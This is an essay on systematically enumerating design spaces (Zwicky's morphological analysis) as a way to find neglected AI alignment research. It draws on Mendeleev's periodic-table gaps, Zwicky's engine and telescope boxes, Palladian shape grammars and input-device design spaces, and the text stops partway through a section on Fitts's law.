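# Systematic enumeration of design spaces as a way to find neglected alignment research

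## What it means to enumerate a design space

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. A newcomer to a crowded line of this research may add little that others would not have found anyway, whereas a good approach that nobody is pursuing leaves a great deal to do. Some researchers have therefore looked for gaps deliberately, by listing the dimensions along which approaches can differ, forming every combination, and checking which combinations nobody has tried.

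A design space is the set of all options that a chosen list of dimensions can describe. Each dimension is called a parameter, and each parameter has a set of possible values. Choosing one value for each parameter gives a configuration, or cell. A cell is empty if nobody knows of any existing work or product that fits it. An empty cell is not necessarily neglected, because a topic is neglected when it gets much less work than its likely value would justify, and many cells are empty for good reasons.

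### The steps

The practice is older than AI. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist, promoted it from about 1940 as the "morphological approach" (morphology is the study of form) and used it on propulsion systems, among other things. *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) reproduces his instructions, which start with a concise statement of the problem and end with the choice of the best solution. The modern version adds a check between those steps.

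1. State the problem. Here it is: how can a developer find out that an AI system is misbehaving?
2. Choose the parameters. Three will do: what the inspector examines, who inspects, and when.
3. List the values of each. The inspector can examine the system's answers, its written reasoning, or its activations (the numbers that pass through the network while it computes). The inspector can be a person without special tools, a second AI system, or an ordinary program. The inspection can take place during training, before release, or afterwards.
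4. Form the configurations. The table of parameters and values, known as a morphological box, already holds them all: 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
5. Remove the inconsistent ones. A person without tools can make nothing of millions of raw activations, so the three configurations that contain this pair go, and 24 remain.
6. Inspect the rest. Somebody searches the literature for each of the 24, marks the cells that already hold work, and judges whether the empty ones deserve any.

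An enumeration is complete only relative to its parameters, although Zwicky spoke of complete coverage of the field. The example has no parameter for what a developer does after the inspector finds something, so even careful work in the last three steps will not reveal a gap there. For an open-ended subject, the list may never be complete. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a full enumeration of AI harms as intractable because there are so many pathways to harm, and works from a taxonomy of hazards instead.

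In practice, people also repeat the steps. The first attempt at step five usually reveals parameters too vague for anyone to say what they conflict with, so practitioners call the step a "garbage detector" (Ritchey, 2015, *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*).

### Counting configurations and pairs

Write n₁, n₂, … for the numbers of values under each parameter. The number of configurations is their product:

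configurations = n₁ × n₂ × … × nₖ

The number of configurations grows very fast as parameters are added. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives the example of seven parameters with six values each, which makes 6⁷ = 279,936 configurations. At one minute each, a person working eight hours a day would need 583 days to look at them all.

The way round this is to check values two at a time. If two values cannot coexist, every configuration that contains both of them is out, and nobody has to look at those configurations singly. The technique, which Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland developed independently for work on future scenarios, now goes by the name of cross-consistency assessment. The number of checks it needs is

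pair checks = the sum of nᵢ × nⱼ over all pairs of parameters

Seven parameters form 21 pairs, and each pair of parameters has 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of values, so Ritchey's example needs 21 × 36 = 756 checks. At a minute each that is less than two working days. An eighth parameter with six values would multiply the configurations by six, to almost 1.7 million, while the checks would rise only to 1,008. (In a very small box there is nothing to gain. The alignment example has 27 configurations and also 27 pairs.)

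Ruling out one pair of values in the seven-parameter example removes all 6⁵ = 7,776 configurations that contain it. Ritchey estimates that pair checks typically cut a box by 90 or even 99 percent. The estimate is based on a practitioner's experience, not a mathematical result, and the cut can be smaller. Kempf (2015), in *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, uses the example of planning a holiday for four friends, with six parameters and 16,200 configurations. Kempf judged 43 of the 397 pairs of values inconsistent, which removed 71 percent of the configurations and left 4,641. In the seven-parameter box, a 90 percent cut would leave about 28,000 configurations, and even a 99 percent cut would leave about 2,800, which is a lot to check one by one against the literature.

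### Three kinds of conflict, and one that pair checks miss

Two values can conflict for logical, empirical or normative reasons. Ritchey gives an example of each from client projects. In a study of Swedish bomb shelters, building in "only largest cities" logically contradicted the policy "all get same shelter quality". In a study of disaster planning, preventing earthquakes was ruled out on empirical grounds, because it was impossible with existing knowledge and technology. The third conflict was normative. Fire chiefs objected to giving rescue services expensive specialised equipment without the training to go with it, which was possible but which they considered bad policy.

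The difference matters in a search for neglected research because some reasons for excluding a pair can change. A logical contradiction is permanent, but an empirical obstacle can disappear, and a normative objection depends on who is doing the assessment. Ritchey adds a bracketed "yet" to the claim that nobody can prevent earthquakes. He therefore tells groups to write down the reason for each exclusion, and allows them to flag a pair as possible but unrealistically expensive, or as dependent on some emerging technology, instead of striking it out. An assessor who strikes out whatever looks odd will remove the unfamiliar combinations that the box was drawn up to find.

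Pair checks also fail to rule out some impossible configurations. In Kempf's holiday example, one configuration combines a trip of 7 to 14 days, an all-inclusive hotel, and a budget of €250 to €500 per person. Any two of these are compatible. A week or more in the hotel is possible on a larger budget, a weekend there can fit this budget, and so can ten days in a tent. But all three together are impossible, because ten days in the hotel cost more than €500 per person.

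A configuration that passes every pair check may still be impossible. Kempf went on to check 678 triples of values from the groups of parameters that seemed most likely to conflict, and judged 144 of them inconsistent, which reduced the 4,641 configurations to 1,786. This was slower than checking pairs and eliminated fewer configurations. Kempf advises against checking every triple, because the holiday problem still has 1,958 of them after the pair checks, and the effort would be wasted on a box with few real conflicts. The usual alternative is Rhyne's approach of skipping triples and reading the configurations that survive the pair checks.

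### Grids and grammars

A morphological box is a grid in which every configuration has the same number of slots, and the total number of configurations is known in advance. A grammar of design is a set of parts and rules for combining them, and it can generate designs of different shapes and sizes, including ones that nobody listed beforehand. In an example in Ritchey, adapted from Zwicky, five forms of energy (kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal, nuclear) in three successive stages make a grid of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 chains. One of these, kinetic to electrical to chemical, describes a hydroelectric plant that charges a battery. The grid has no place for a chain with four stages. Replacing the three slots with one rule, "add another conversion to the end of any chain", gives a small grammar that produces chains of every length. Designers have written far richer grammars, including ones for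 buildings and charts. The disadvantage of a grammar is that, unlike a grid, it may have no finite list of designs to check off, so nobody can say what share of the space remains unexplored.

### What an empty cell can mean

Suppose the checks are done and a cell is still empty. There are at least six explanations.

- The combination is impossible, and the checks missed it, as with the ten-day hotel stay.
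- It is possible and worthless. Someone could do it, and nobody would be better off.
- It is not yet feasible, because it waits on a tool or a discovery.
- People have tried it and published nothing, perhaps because it failed.
- It is an artefact of the parameters. The list of dimensions has produced a combination of words to which nothing in the world corresponds, or has split one thing between two cells so that one of them looks vacant.
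- People have overlooked it.

Of these six explanations for an empty cell, the searcher hopes only for the last, and even an overlooked cell counts as neglected only if it is worth filling. All six look the same on the grid. The third is a reason to come back later. A literature search cannot detect the fourth, so someone has to ask the people who would have tried.

### Mendeleev's gaps

Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table is the best-known case of blank squares leading to successful predictions. He arranged the known elements by atomic weight, in rows that placed elements with similar chemistry in the same column. This left some squares empty, and he predicted that unknown elements belonged there.

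Mendeleev could predict a good deal about a missing element from the position of its gap in the table. *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (Scerri and Worrall, 2001) explains that his stated method was to average the properties of the element's four neighbours, above, below, left and right. He tested the method on selenium, a known element. Its neighbours give an atomic weight of about 78.6, and the measured value was 79. In 1869 Mendeleev entered question marks at weights 45, 68 and 70, and chemists later found scandium at 44.6, gallium at 69.2 and germanium at 72. He did not always apply the method strictly, though. It would have put gallium at 70.9, but in his fuller predictions he wrote "about 69" without explaining the adjustment.

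The discovery of those three elements between 1875 and 1886 made Mendeleev's name, but the rest of his record is more mixed. *Mendeleev's predictions* (Stewart, 2018) goes through his predictions one by one and reports a tally by Eric Scerri, a philosopher of science who specialises in the periodic table. Scerri counted eight successes and seven failures. The successes are the famous three and five elements that Mendeleev mentioned only in passing, now called technetium, rhenium, polonium, francium and protactinium. Scerri concluded that getting about half of the predictions right is no great achievement.

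Mendeleev's exact success rate depends on what counts as one prediction. In a reader's comment under Oxford University Press' *Dmitri Mendeleev's lost elements*, Scerri counts 18 predicted elements, of which 9 were discovered, again half. Scerri and Worrall, who consider more of the roughly 65 versions of the table that Mendeleev drew, think perhaps a majority of the predictions failed.

The causes of the failures are more instructive than their number. Five of the seven fell in one stretch of the table. After barium comes a run of very similar metals, the lanthanides, which interrupts the pattern of the earlier rows. Mendeleev kept to the pattern, so his table had places that no element could fill. Stewart argues that these five failures should count as one mistake. That is fair to Mendeleev as a chemist, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding which blank squares to investigate,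 because a single bad assumption about the axes had produced five blanks that each looked as good as the one that turned out to be technetium. The other two failures were supposed elements lighter than hydrogen, one of them the substance of the ether through which physicists then thought light travelled. Mendeleev calculated their weights by extending numerical ratios beyond the edge of the known table.

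The horizontal axis had a deeper problem, because atomic weight rises unevenly from one element to the next. Part of one row in Mendeleev's 1904 table runs 39.1, 40.1, 44.1, 48.1, and the weights alone can't be used to tell that no element is missing between 40.1 and 44.1. In 1913 the English physicist Henry Moseley found that the X-rays given off by successive elements follow a simple rule if each element is assigned a whole number, its atomic number, which is the number of protons in the nucleus. Gaps on that axis are unambiguous, because each skipped whole number is a missing element. Scerri's *Henry Moseley and a tale of seven elements* recounts that exactly seven elements were missing between hydrogen and uranium, and that scientists had identified all seven by 1945, three of them only after making them artificially.

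So the value of a blank square depends on the axes. If they track an underlying law, as atomic number does, the law implies that something belongs in the gap and roughly what it will be like. The parameters in the inspection example above are just convenient headings, so a blank square there shows only that no one has yet combined those particular headings. No known law determines whether a second AI system examining activations after release would be a workable method.

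### The yield of a search

Without such a law, somebody has to pick out the promising cells by judgement, and a little arithmetic shows what to expect. Let p be the share of empty cells that are productive, meaning that work on them would lead to results other people use. Let s be the chance that the screening picks a productive cell, and f the chance that it picks an unproductive one by mistake. The yield, the share of the picked cells that turn out to be productive, is

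yield = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

In a hypothetical example, 1 percent of 1,000 empty cells are productive, and screening selects 80 percent of the productive cells and 10 percent of the unproductive ones. It therefore selects 8 of the 10 productive cells and 99 of the 990 unproductive ones, so 8 of the 107 follow-ups succeed, or about 7.5 percent. This is far better than the 1 percent success rate of choosing cells at random, but more than nine out of ten follow-ups still fail.

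The same structure appears in other searches for rare things. *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, a paper on medical research, makes the probability that a finding is true depend on how likely it was beforehand, the study's power to detect a real effect, and the threshold for significance, which correspond to p, s and f. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) model drug discovery as a chain of screens, each of which multiplies the ratio of good candidates to bad ones by s/f. In the illustration, that ratio begins at 1 to 99, and one screen with s/f = 8 raises it to 8 to 99. A second, equally good screen with independent errors would raise it to 64 to 99, a yield of 39 percent.

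A bigger grid does not raise the yield, because ten times as many cells of the same quality give ten times as many successes and ten times as many wasted projects. Catching every productive cell would help only a little (in the illustration, s = 100% gives 9.2 percent). Reducing mistaken picks helps much more, since lowering f from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the yield to about 45 percent. Scannell and Bosley reach a similar conclusion from a fuller model. They find that when good candidates are rare, raising the correlation between a laboratory test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 can be worth as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. A computer can fill in a grid in seconds, so the hard part is judging cells reliably before anyone has worked on them. Nobody has measured p, s or f for alignment, so the formula can only show how the yield would respond to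 each.

### Four questions

Finding an element that fills a predicted gap may not show that the table guided the discovery. Mendeleev described gallium in print years before Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found it, but Scerri and Worrall stress that Lecoq de Boisbaudran did not know of the prediction. He found the element through laboratory work of a quite different kind, and later maintained that knowing of the prediction would, if anything, have hindered him. Hafnium is a better case for the table. In the 1920s the chemist Friedrich Paneth reasoned from its expected place there that it would occur in the same ores as zirconium, which gave people somewhere to look.

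Anyone who credits an enumeration with a piece of research therefore has four questions to answer.

1. Did the enumeration name the cell first? Someone who draws the grid afterwards can find a square for any success.
2. Did work follow? Many grids end as a figure in a paper.
3. Did the work produce something others use? A filled cell can be as worthless as an empty one.
4. Did the enumeration cause it? For gallium the answer is no, although the answer to each of the other three is yes.

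## Zwicky's engines and telescopes, and later tests of his method

Fritz Zwicky was the most active user of the method he promoted. He worked at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) from 1925, searched the sky for exploding stars, and in 1943 became director of research at the rocket company Aerojet. He credited the morphological approach with much of this work. In *Morphological astronomy*, Zwicky (1957) proposed a fair test of the approach, which was that its users must produce results that less systematic research would have missed, or reached only with much more time and effort. His own record is hard to test this way, because most of the evidence that a morphological box led to a discovery is his own account, often given years later.

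### The box of engines

Zwicky's best-known box, which he published in 1962, covers propulsion systems. It has six parameters with between two and four values each. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) gives the total as 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 576 configurations. Nobody needs pair checks at that size, because a person who spent a minute on each configuration would finish in less than ten hours.

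Zwicky's names for his engines show how such a box produces ideas. An ordinary ramjet, which he called an aeroduct, takes in air at the front, burns fuel in it and drives the hot gas out behind. If the surrounding medium is water instead of air, the engine is a hydrojet and needs a fuel that reacts with water. A terrajet bores through rock on a fuel that reacts with minerals, and a version that fires in pulses is a terrapulse. Zwicky (1961), in *The March Into Inner and Outer Space*, said he conceived the hydrojets in 1943 as a result of his morphological analysis of all jet engines that run on chemical propellants.

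The 1962 box cannot confirm this, because it appeared nineteen years after the idea. Zwicky's *Halley lecture* (1948), delivered at Oxford, gives the account some support, since it already mentions a systematic analysis of propulsive power plants during the previous decade. Ten months later, Time's *Underwater Jet* (1949) described an engine that Zwicky had developed for the US Navy, a chamber open at both ends in which incoming water met a propellant that reacted with it. So he did not invent the analysis afterwards to explain an engine that had become famous. We still have to rely on his memory for whether the table or the engine came first in 1943.

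Other people reached underwater jets by a different route. In a Caltech thesis, Baronowski (1944) started from the problem that a rocket motor used so much fuel that it would probably drive a torpedo no further than 1,500 yards. The proposed alternative was to inject compressed gas into water and let the expanding gas push the water out. Anderson, Rush and McClellan (1947), in *Development of a Hydroduct*, tested several duct designs based on that principle, with hydrogen as one of the gases. Zwicky's version differed in making its own gas from the reaction between fuel and water. But the general idea of a jet engine for water was circulating at Caltech, and somebody might well have filled the cell without a table.

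By 1951, enough work had followed for Aerojet-General to publish a retrospective, *Fundamentals of Hydrojet Propulsion and Historical Review*. An Aerojet patent, *Jet propulsion device for operation submerged in water*, describes an engine that turns the water inside it to steam and runs better at greater depth. Zwicky recalled running a motor in 1944 that burned aluminium and lithium with water as the oxidiser. Engineers are still interested in this kind of reaction. Dinisman, Eisen and Gany studied torpedo-like vehicles whose fuel contains aluminium or magnesium that reacts with the water they take in. Their paper, *Performance of Water-Augmented Metallized Hybrid Propellant Ram Rocket During Underwater Motion*, reports that these metals substantially raised the thrust obtained from a given amount of fuel. The combination was therefore worth trying, however Zwicky arrived at it.

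The terrajet came from the same analysis but was much less successful. Zwicky wanted it for mining, for freeing clogged oil-bearing strata and for underground military installations. In 1961 he complained that American inventors had "talked to deaf ears" and that the Russians had already built such engines, but he gave no evidence that the Russians had. The table lists water and rock as two values of one parameter, and a reader couldn't tell from it that water would lead to decades of research and rock to almost nothing.

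Zwicky's patents don't establish what the morphological box contributed, because a patent has to describe the invention but need not explain how the idea arose. The astronomer Jesse Greenstein put the number of patents at 25 in *Remembering Zwicky* (Engineering and Science, 1974). Ritchey says that some of those in jet propulsion owed their existence to the morphological approach, but doesn't identify them. One patent that Zwicky shared with three colleagues, *Operation of Jet Propulsion Motors with Nitroparaffin* (Zwicky, Ewing and colleagues, 1948), concerns a fuel. In the Halley lecture, Zwicky gave part of the credit to the wartime emergency, which he said had supplied the means to build what the analysis suggested. He said this luck "contributed largely to the successes achieved".

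Engineers still draw boxes of this kind. The National Academies' *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003) includes a table that defines 20 power plants by combining one choice from each of two columns, and it immediately rules out some of the continuous-flow ones as physically impossible. The table is a useful map of the field, but Zwicky had a more ambitious use in mind.

### The box of telescopes

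The telescope box dates from the Halley lecture. One parameter is the ratio of the energy entering the telescope to the energy that the recording instrument absorbs, which can be greater than, equal to or less than one. Another is the recording device, such as a photographic plate, an ionisation chamber or a photocell. A third is what the optical parts do to the light (reflect it, refract it or diffract it). Álvarez and Ritchey say that Zwicky used the box mainly to show how the method works, and they name no telescope that came from it. He also proposed parameters for observing the sky in general, including where to put the instruments and whether to man them, but did not make a full table of them.

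The telescope that made Zwicky known as an observer is twelve years older than the box. In *The Power of Morphological Thinking*, a review of a biography of Zwicky, the physicist Freeman Dyson (2020) writes that Zwicky persuaded a friend, the optician Bernhard Schmidt, to build Caltech an 18-inch telescope of his new design, which could photograph a hundred times as much sky at once as other telescopes. Between 1936 and 1941, Zwicky and one assistant surveyed large areas of sky with it and found twenty supernovae (exploding stars). The whole project cost about $50,000 over ten years. Later sky surveys followed the same pattern.

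Zwicky credited morphological thinking for the decision to make the survey, and Dyson accepts this. But in the passage Dyson quotes, Zwicky says he promoted the telescope "for the specific task of supernovae". He knew what he wanted to find, and a friend had just invented the right instrument. His judgement was excellent, but he could have made it without any list of telescopes. The contents page of *Morphological Astronomy* puts the record of the 18-inch telescope in the chapter on morphological research, between a section on the method and one on plans for applying it, so by 1957 Zwicky was using the telescope to illustrate the method.

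Dyson also credits the method with Zwicky's discovery of dark matter in 1933. Zwicky found that the galaxies in a large cluster were moving too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them together, and calculated that the cluster must contain about four hundred times more mass than astronomers could see. Dyson doesn't describe any list of alternatives that led to this discovery, and accounts differ on when Zwicky began using the method. Greenstein dates Zwicky's philosophical interest in it from 1933. In 1948 Zwicky said that its first full and conscious use was perhaps during the war, but in 1971 he wrote that he had applied its principles to astronomy from about 1930.

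Part of the difficulty is that Zwicky defined the method so broadly that almost any careful discovery counts as a success for it. In the Halley lecture he called it "nothing more than an orderly way of looking at things" and claimed Michael Faraday as a practitioner, because Faraday had looked systematically for connections between electricity, magnetism and the other forces. He expected many scientists to recognise that they had been using the method all along.

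### Gaps between known objects

The best evidence that Zwicky could predict what would fill a gap comes from faint galaxies. Zwicky and Zwicky (1971) recall in *Catalogue of Selected Compact Galaxies and of Post-Eruptive Galaxies* that the leading observers of the 1930s, Edwin Hubble and Walter Baade, thought that galaxies varied little around a typical brightness and denied that any were much fainter than a hundred million suns. Zwicky reasoned that objects have a narrow range of sizes only if something restricts them, as happens with atoms and animals. He saw no such cause for galaxies and concluded that small ones must exist. He searched for them after the Schmidt telescope began work in the autumn of 1936 and soon found two, in the constellations Leo and Sextans.

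Hubble, who had no wish to flatter Zwicky, had credited the two galaxies to Baade in a magazine article, but he published a correction in 1941. He wrote that Zwicky had picked them out on his photographs as objects that "fulfilled his criteria for dwarf systems", and that Baade had then verified them with a larger telescope. Zwicky therefore had his criteria before he found the galaxies. Later surveys found dozens more.

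Here Zwicky searched along a single dimension, brightness, rather than through a morphological box, and he had a physical argument that the dimension should have no gap. He called this "directed intuition" and listed it as a separate method from the box. Greenstein noticed that it relied on a belief that whatever could exist in nature did exist. That is a reasonable assumption in astrophysics, because gravity has acted on a great deal of matter for billions of years. It led Zwicky to neutron stars in 1933, some thirty years before anyone observed one, and to the extremely dense bodies that he called "objects Hades" and others call black holes. It also led him to "pygmy stars", which Greenstein says do not exist. The assumption doesn't hold for a table of engines or research methods, where a cell stays empty until someone decides to fill it.

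Zwicky also correctly predicted very compact galaxies, but the prediction did not lead him to the first one. He came across it by accident in 1938, on photographs he had taken to look for faint blue stars, and listed it as a star.

### Mines in the air, small bombs and fast boats

Zwicky had plenty of ideas for air defence but chose badly among them. In 1940 he went to Britain to promote what he called long aerial mines. A parachute, balloon or helicopter would hold up a long vertical wire with explosives at the bottom. An aircraft that flew into the wire would drag the explosives up against its own wing. Dyson reports that Patrick Blackett, a physicist and former naval officer, objected that German aircraft could cross the coast in far less time than it took to lay the barrier, that the mines would need constant replacement, and that simple attachments to the wings would defeat them. Another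 physicist, Frederick Lindemann, liked the idea and convinced Winston Churchill, who insisted on considerable efforts to test and deploy the mines, but nobody ever tested one in operation.

Zwicky next offered the Swiss government a plan for fighter aircraft on floating runways hidden on mountain lakes, but the government declined. Dyson remarks pointedly that Zwicky never imagined the two inventions that gave the Allies an advantage, microwave radar and code-breaking with computers. A list of ways to destroy aircraft could have included the mines, but not radar, which finds aircraft, or code-breaking, which reveals the enemy's plans. Zwicky would have had to state the problem differently to reach either invention, and his method starts from that statement.

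Dyson repeats an old joke that the morphological method always leads to the right decision, provided your name is Zwicky. Zwicky himself apologised in 1957 for drawing mostly on his own research, because no other investigator had yet applied the method constructively. Dyson's exception is Theodore Taylor, a physicist who learned the method from Zwicky as a student at Caltech. After the war, Taylor designed nuclear weapons at Los Alamos by imagining all possible arrangements of the nuclear material and picking those that best suited particular military missions. He became the laboratory's leading developer of small weapons, and Dyson credits the method with the whole class of tactical nuclear arms.

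Taylor then did the same for spacecraft and settled on Project Orion, a ship that would use a long series of small nuclear explosions to carry a thousand tons to Mars in a few months. The project ended after the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in space. Dyson thinks Orion demonstrates both the power and the limits of morphological thinking. He worked on the project, so he is well informed but hardly detached. Taylor is a weak counterexample to the joke because he was Zwicky's friend and learned the method from him in person. His success does not show that a stranger could get the same results from the books.

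The Norris brothers, who ran an engineering firm in Sussex, are better evidence that people other than Zwicky can use the method. They used it to develop the Bluebird hydroplane and cars, which set eight world speed records, and Ken Norris described their practice in a 1963 conference paper. Álvarez and Ritchey call the brothers' work the classic early application by anyone other than Zwicky. Norris discussed the method's possible weaknesses as well as its strengths, and suggested that computers might take over the elimination of solutions to make it "less dependent upon the engineer's intuition". So the engineers were doing a good part of the screening by intuition. No rival team of equal skill worked without the method, so it is impossible to tell from the records how much it helped.

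Bluebird and the aerial mines also differ in how soon someone could tell whether the idea was good. A record attempt ends with a measured speed, and engineers can test models and parts long before it. The mines' value depended on how an enemy would respond, which Zwicky judged less accurately than Blackett did. In the yield formula, a large supply of unusual ideas helps only someone who can keep the rate of mistaken picks low.

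### Experiments with morphological charts

Engineering teachers use a simplified box called a morphological chart. Each row is a function the product must perform, and its entries are ways to perform it. A designer picks one entry from each row and combines them into a concept. Because students can do this in a classroom, researchers can vary the chart and compare the results, whereas Zwicky's career offers no such comparison.

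In 2012 Smith, Richardson, Summers and Mocko tested whether the size and shape of the chart matter. *Concept Exploration Through Morphological Charts* describes two experiments in which students designed either a burrito folder or a pet feeder. The first compared a tall chart, which had more functions, with a wide one, which had more means. The second used four charts, two like those in the first experiment and two that were nearly square. Students were more likely to arrive at high-quality concepts when the chart held less information, such as fewer functions, except that students using the largest chart did no worse than those using the smaller ones.

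Functions might matter more than means because adding functions can produce more combinations. A hypothetical chart with 24 entries holds 3⁸ = 6,561 concepts if it has eight functions with three means each, but only 8³ = 512 if it has three functions with eight means each. The eight-function chart also requires more fitting together, since each concept has 28 pairs of parts that must work with each other, compared with three pairs in a three-part concept. This does not explain why the largest chart did as well as it did.

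The experiments tested only a narrow part of what matters to someone looking for neglected ideas. Every group worked from a chart, so the results cannot show whether a chart is better than a blank sheet of paper. The researchers also designed the charts themselves, whereas in a real search choosing the parameters is the hardest part and the easiest to get wrong. And they rated the quality of product concepts, which are a long way from a burrito folder that somebody has built and sold. Gero, Jiang and Williams, in the *ICDC 2012 Podium Proceedings* (2012), studied a still earlier stage, how designers' thinking differs when they use structured and unstructured techniques. Classroom studies often rate the novelty and quality of sketches because a class lasts only an hour or two. To find out whether enumeration leads to useful inventions, someone would have to follow the ideas for years.

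### The defence that the method clarifies concepts

Defenders of the method point to benefits other than discoveries. Ritchey argues that the pair checks expose vague parameters and so force group members to agree on what they mean. The finished table also records the group's judgements, so an outsider can see where a conclusion came from and dispute it. Ritchey rejects the complaint that so much structure stifles free thinking, arguing that Zwicky meant complete coverage to push people to the limits of what they could conceive.

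Zwicky's work on galaxies shows how this can help. He complained that astronomers had never properly defined a galaxy, and sorted the objects by mass and brightness, regardless of what they were made of. He also pointed out that the two most widely used catalogues, with about 13,000 objects between them, contained nothing above a certain surface brightness (the amount of light from each patch of an object's image). Astronomers had supposed that the catalogues covered every possible type of galaxy. Zwicky called galaxies above the limit compact, and Greenstein confirms that they became especially important after the discovery of quasars, which are very luminous, distant objects. Zwicky's definition made clear what the catalogues had left out, though he had already found some compact galaxies when he proposed it.

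This is a real benefit, but it is different from finding neglected work, and someone who defends the method only on this ground is no longer claiming that it finds such work. The benefit can also be tested. In 1998 Ritchey's agency was planning to give the same box to different groups and compare which pairs of values each group ruled out. Similar judgements would suggest that the parameters were clear, although they would not show that the parameters were the right ones. A fair trial would also need a group that spent the same hours only writing definitions, since that might clarify the concepts just as well.

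### Answers to the four questions

The table puts the main cases to the four questions about credit.

| Case | Did the enumeration name it first? | Did work follow? | Did others use the result? | Did the enumeration cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrojet | Yes, on Zwicky's word | Yes | The Navy backed it | Possibly, but others were working on underwater jets |
| Terrajet | Yes, on Zwicky's word | Little or none | No known use | Nothing to explain |
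| Sky survey | No, the telescope box came later | Yes | Yes | Zwicky said so, but he already had a target |
| Dark matter | No sign of it | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Dwarf galaxies | No box, but he predicted them | Yes | Yes | An argument about a gap did |
| Aerial mines | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Small nuclear weapons | Yes, according to Dyson | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to Dyson |
| Bluebird | Unclear | Yes | It set eight records | Unclear |

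Only Taylor's weapons get a yes in every column, and two of the four rest on Dyson's account. We can't estimate the method's yield from these cases, because they are the ones that people remembered. Álvarez and Ritchey say that Zwicky made scores of morphological studies, on subjects including justice in the space age and language teaching, and that many are unpublished and held in an archive in Glarus, his home town in Switzerland.

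## Grammars for buildings, input devices and charts

Zwicky chose among the combinations in his boxes largely by his own judgement. Designers of input devices and charts can often estimate whether a combination will work before anyone builds it, because psychologists have measured how fast people can point at things and how accurately they compare lengths, angles and colours. Many of these designers also use a grammar, which is a set of rules for combining parts, instead of a fixed grid.

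### Palladio's villas

The architect Andrea Palladio published plans of about two dozen country villas in his *Four Books of Architecture* (1570). The plans resemble one another closely, and *The Palladian grammar* (Stiny and Mitchell, 1978) gives 72 rules that generate plans of the same kind. Each rule lets one shape replace another.

A designer who follows the rules starts from a single labelled point and goes through eight stages. The designer first lays out a grid of rectangles, symmetrical about a central axis and usually five across by three deep, and then adds an outer wall. In the third stage, the designer merges neighbouring rectangles into larger rooms, the same way on the left and right. Every room must be a rectangle, except that one room on the axis may be shaped like an I, a T or a cross. In the remaining stages, the designer shifts a few inner walls, adds porticos, columns,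 windows and doors, and erases the labels. For the Villa Malcontenta near Venice, the rules produce a cross-shaped hall in the middle, a portico with columns at one end of the axis, and a stretch of wall at the other end displaced by half its own thickness.

In *Counting Palladian Plans* (1978), Stiny and Mitchell listed every room layout that the grammar allows on two sizes of grid: 20 on a three-by-three grid and 210 on a five-by-three grid, counting a layout and its front-to-back mirror image as one. Palladio's book shows about two dozen villas of any kind, so he never published roughly nine in ten of the 230 layouts.

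The simplest group of three-by-three layouts shows how the count works. In this group, no room extends from the side columns into the middle one. Two lines separate the plan's three rows, and each line must keep some wall, or the grid would have only two rows. The wall can remain in the middle column, in the side columns, or in both, so each line has three options. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 layouts, or 6 if mirror images count as the same layout. The other 14 layouts have rooms that cross between columns.

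Listing the layouts did not show which of them were good. *An Evaluation of Palladian Plans* (Stiny and Gips, 1978) proposed aesthetic criteria and applied them to both complete catalogues, but nobody had a measured standard of beauty to compare the criteria with. The catalogues also leave out much of what an architect has to decide. *A Possible Palladian Villa* (1991) points out that choosing the actual dimensions and proportions involves further rules.

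Another difficulty with using a grammar to find gaps is that different grammars can generate the same buildings. *A new palladian shape grammar* starts from this idea and recreates Palladio's villas with a grammar that subdivides a plan instead of merging small rectangles. Two grammars might agree on every villa Palladio drew and still disagree about which others are possible, so reproducing the known examples is weak evidence that a grammar generates the right unknown ones.

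Stiny and Mitchell were mainly trying to define a style. They wanted a grammar to explain what the Palladian villas have in common, to let someone decide whether another building belongs with them, and to provide a way to design new ones, though they did not suggest that more were needed.

### Describing a pointing device

By 1990 computer users could buy mice, tablets, dial boxes, gloves and even body suits to control their machines. Card, Mackinlay and Robertson, three researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, tried to organise this market and find openings for new products. They gave a first version of their analysis in *The Design Space of Input Devices* (1990) and extended it in *A Morphological Analysis of the Design Space of Input Devices* (1991). They cited Zwicky's work on jet engines as a precedent, though in 1990 they wrote only that such a method had, "it is claimed",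 led to surprising inventions.

They describe a simple device by six things: the physical property it senses, the range of possible inputs, its current state, the rule that turns inputs into outputs, the range of outputs, and anything else that matters about how it works. The volume knob of a radio senses rotation between 0 and 270 degrees and passes the angle on unchanged. The knob that switches between AM and FM turns through 90 degrees but has only three outputs, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees.

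The property that a device senses can be linear or rotary, a position or a force, and absolute or relative, which makes eight possibilities. Each can apply to any of the three spatial axes, so the full table has 24 cells. Simple devices can be combined into larger ones in three ways, and a mouse uses all three. It merges two sensors, one for sideways movement and one for forward movement, to cover a plane. It also has three buttons laid out on the same case, and its output connects to the input of another device, the cursor on the screen, which the same notation covers even though it is only software.

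Card and colleagues plotted the devices from two earlier classifications on this table, and all of them fitted except voice input. Any new set of linked points is a possible device. The 24 cells alone allow 2²⁴ − 1 selections, almost 17 million, without counting the different ways to link the sensors or how finely each could measure. Card and colleagues acknowledged that many of these devices would be undesirable, so they needed a quick way to test them.

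### Why the mouse beats the headmouse

One test was how much desk space a device needs to reach the menus at the top of a 19-inch screen from anywhere on it. A tablet needs about 173 square inches and a mouse about 43, while a trackball needs 4 whatever the screen size. The other test was speed, and it ruled out a product that was already on sale.

The speed test uses Fitts's law, a regularity that the psychologist Paul Fitts described in 1954. Pointing takes longer if the target is further away or smaller. In the version that Card and colleagues used for their calculations,

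difficulty (in bits) = log₂(distance ÷ target size + 0.5)

time = difficulty ÷ bandwidth

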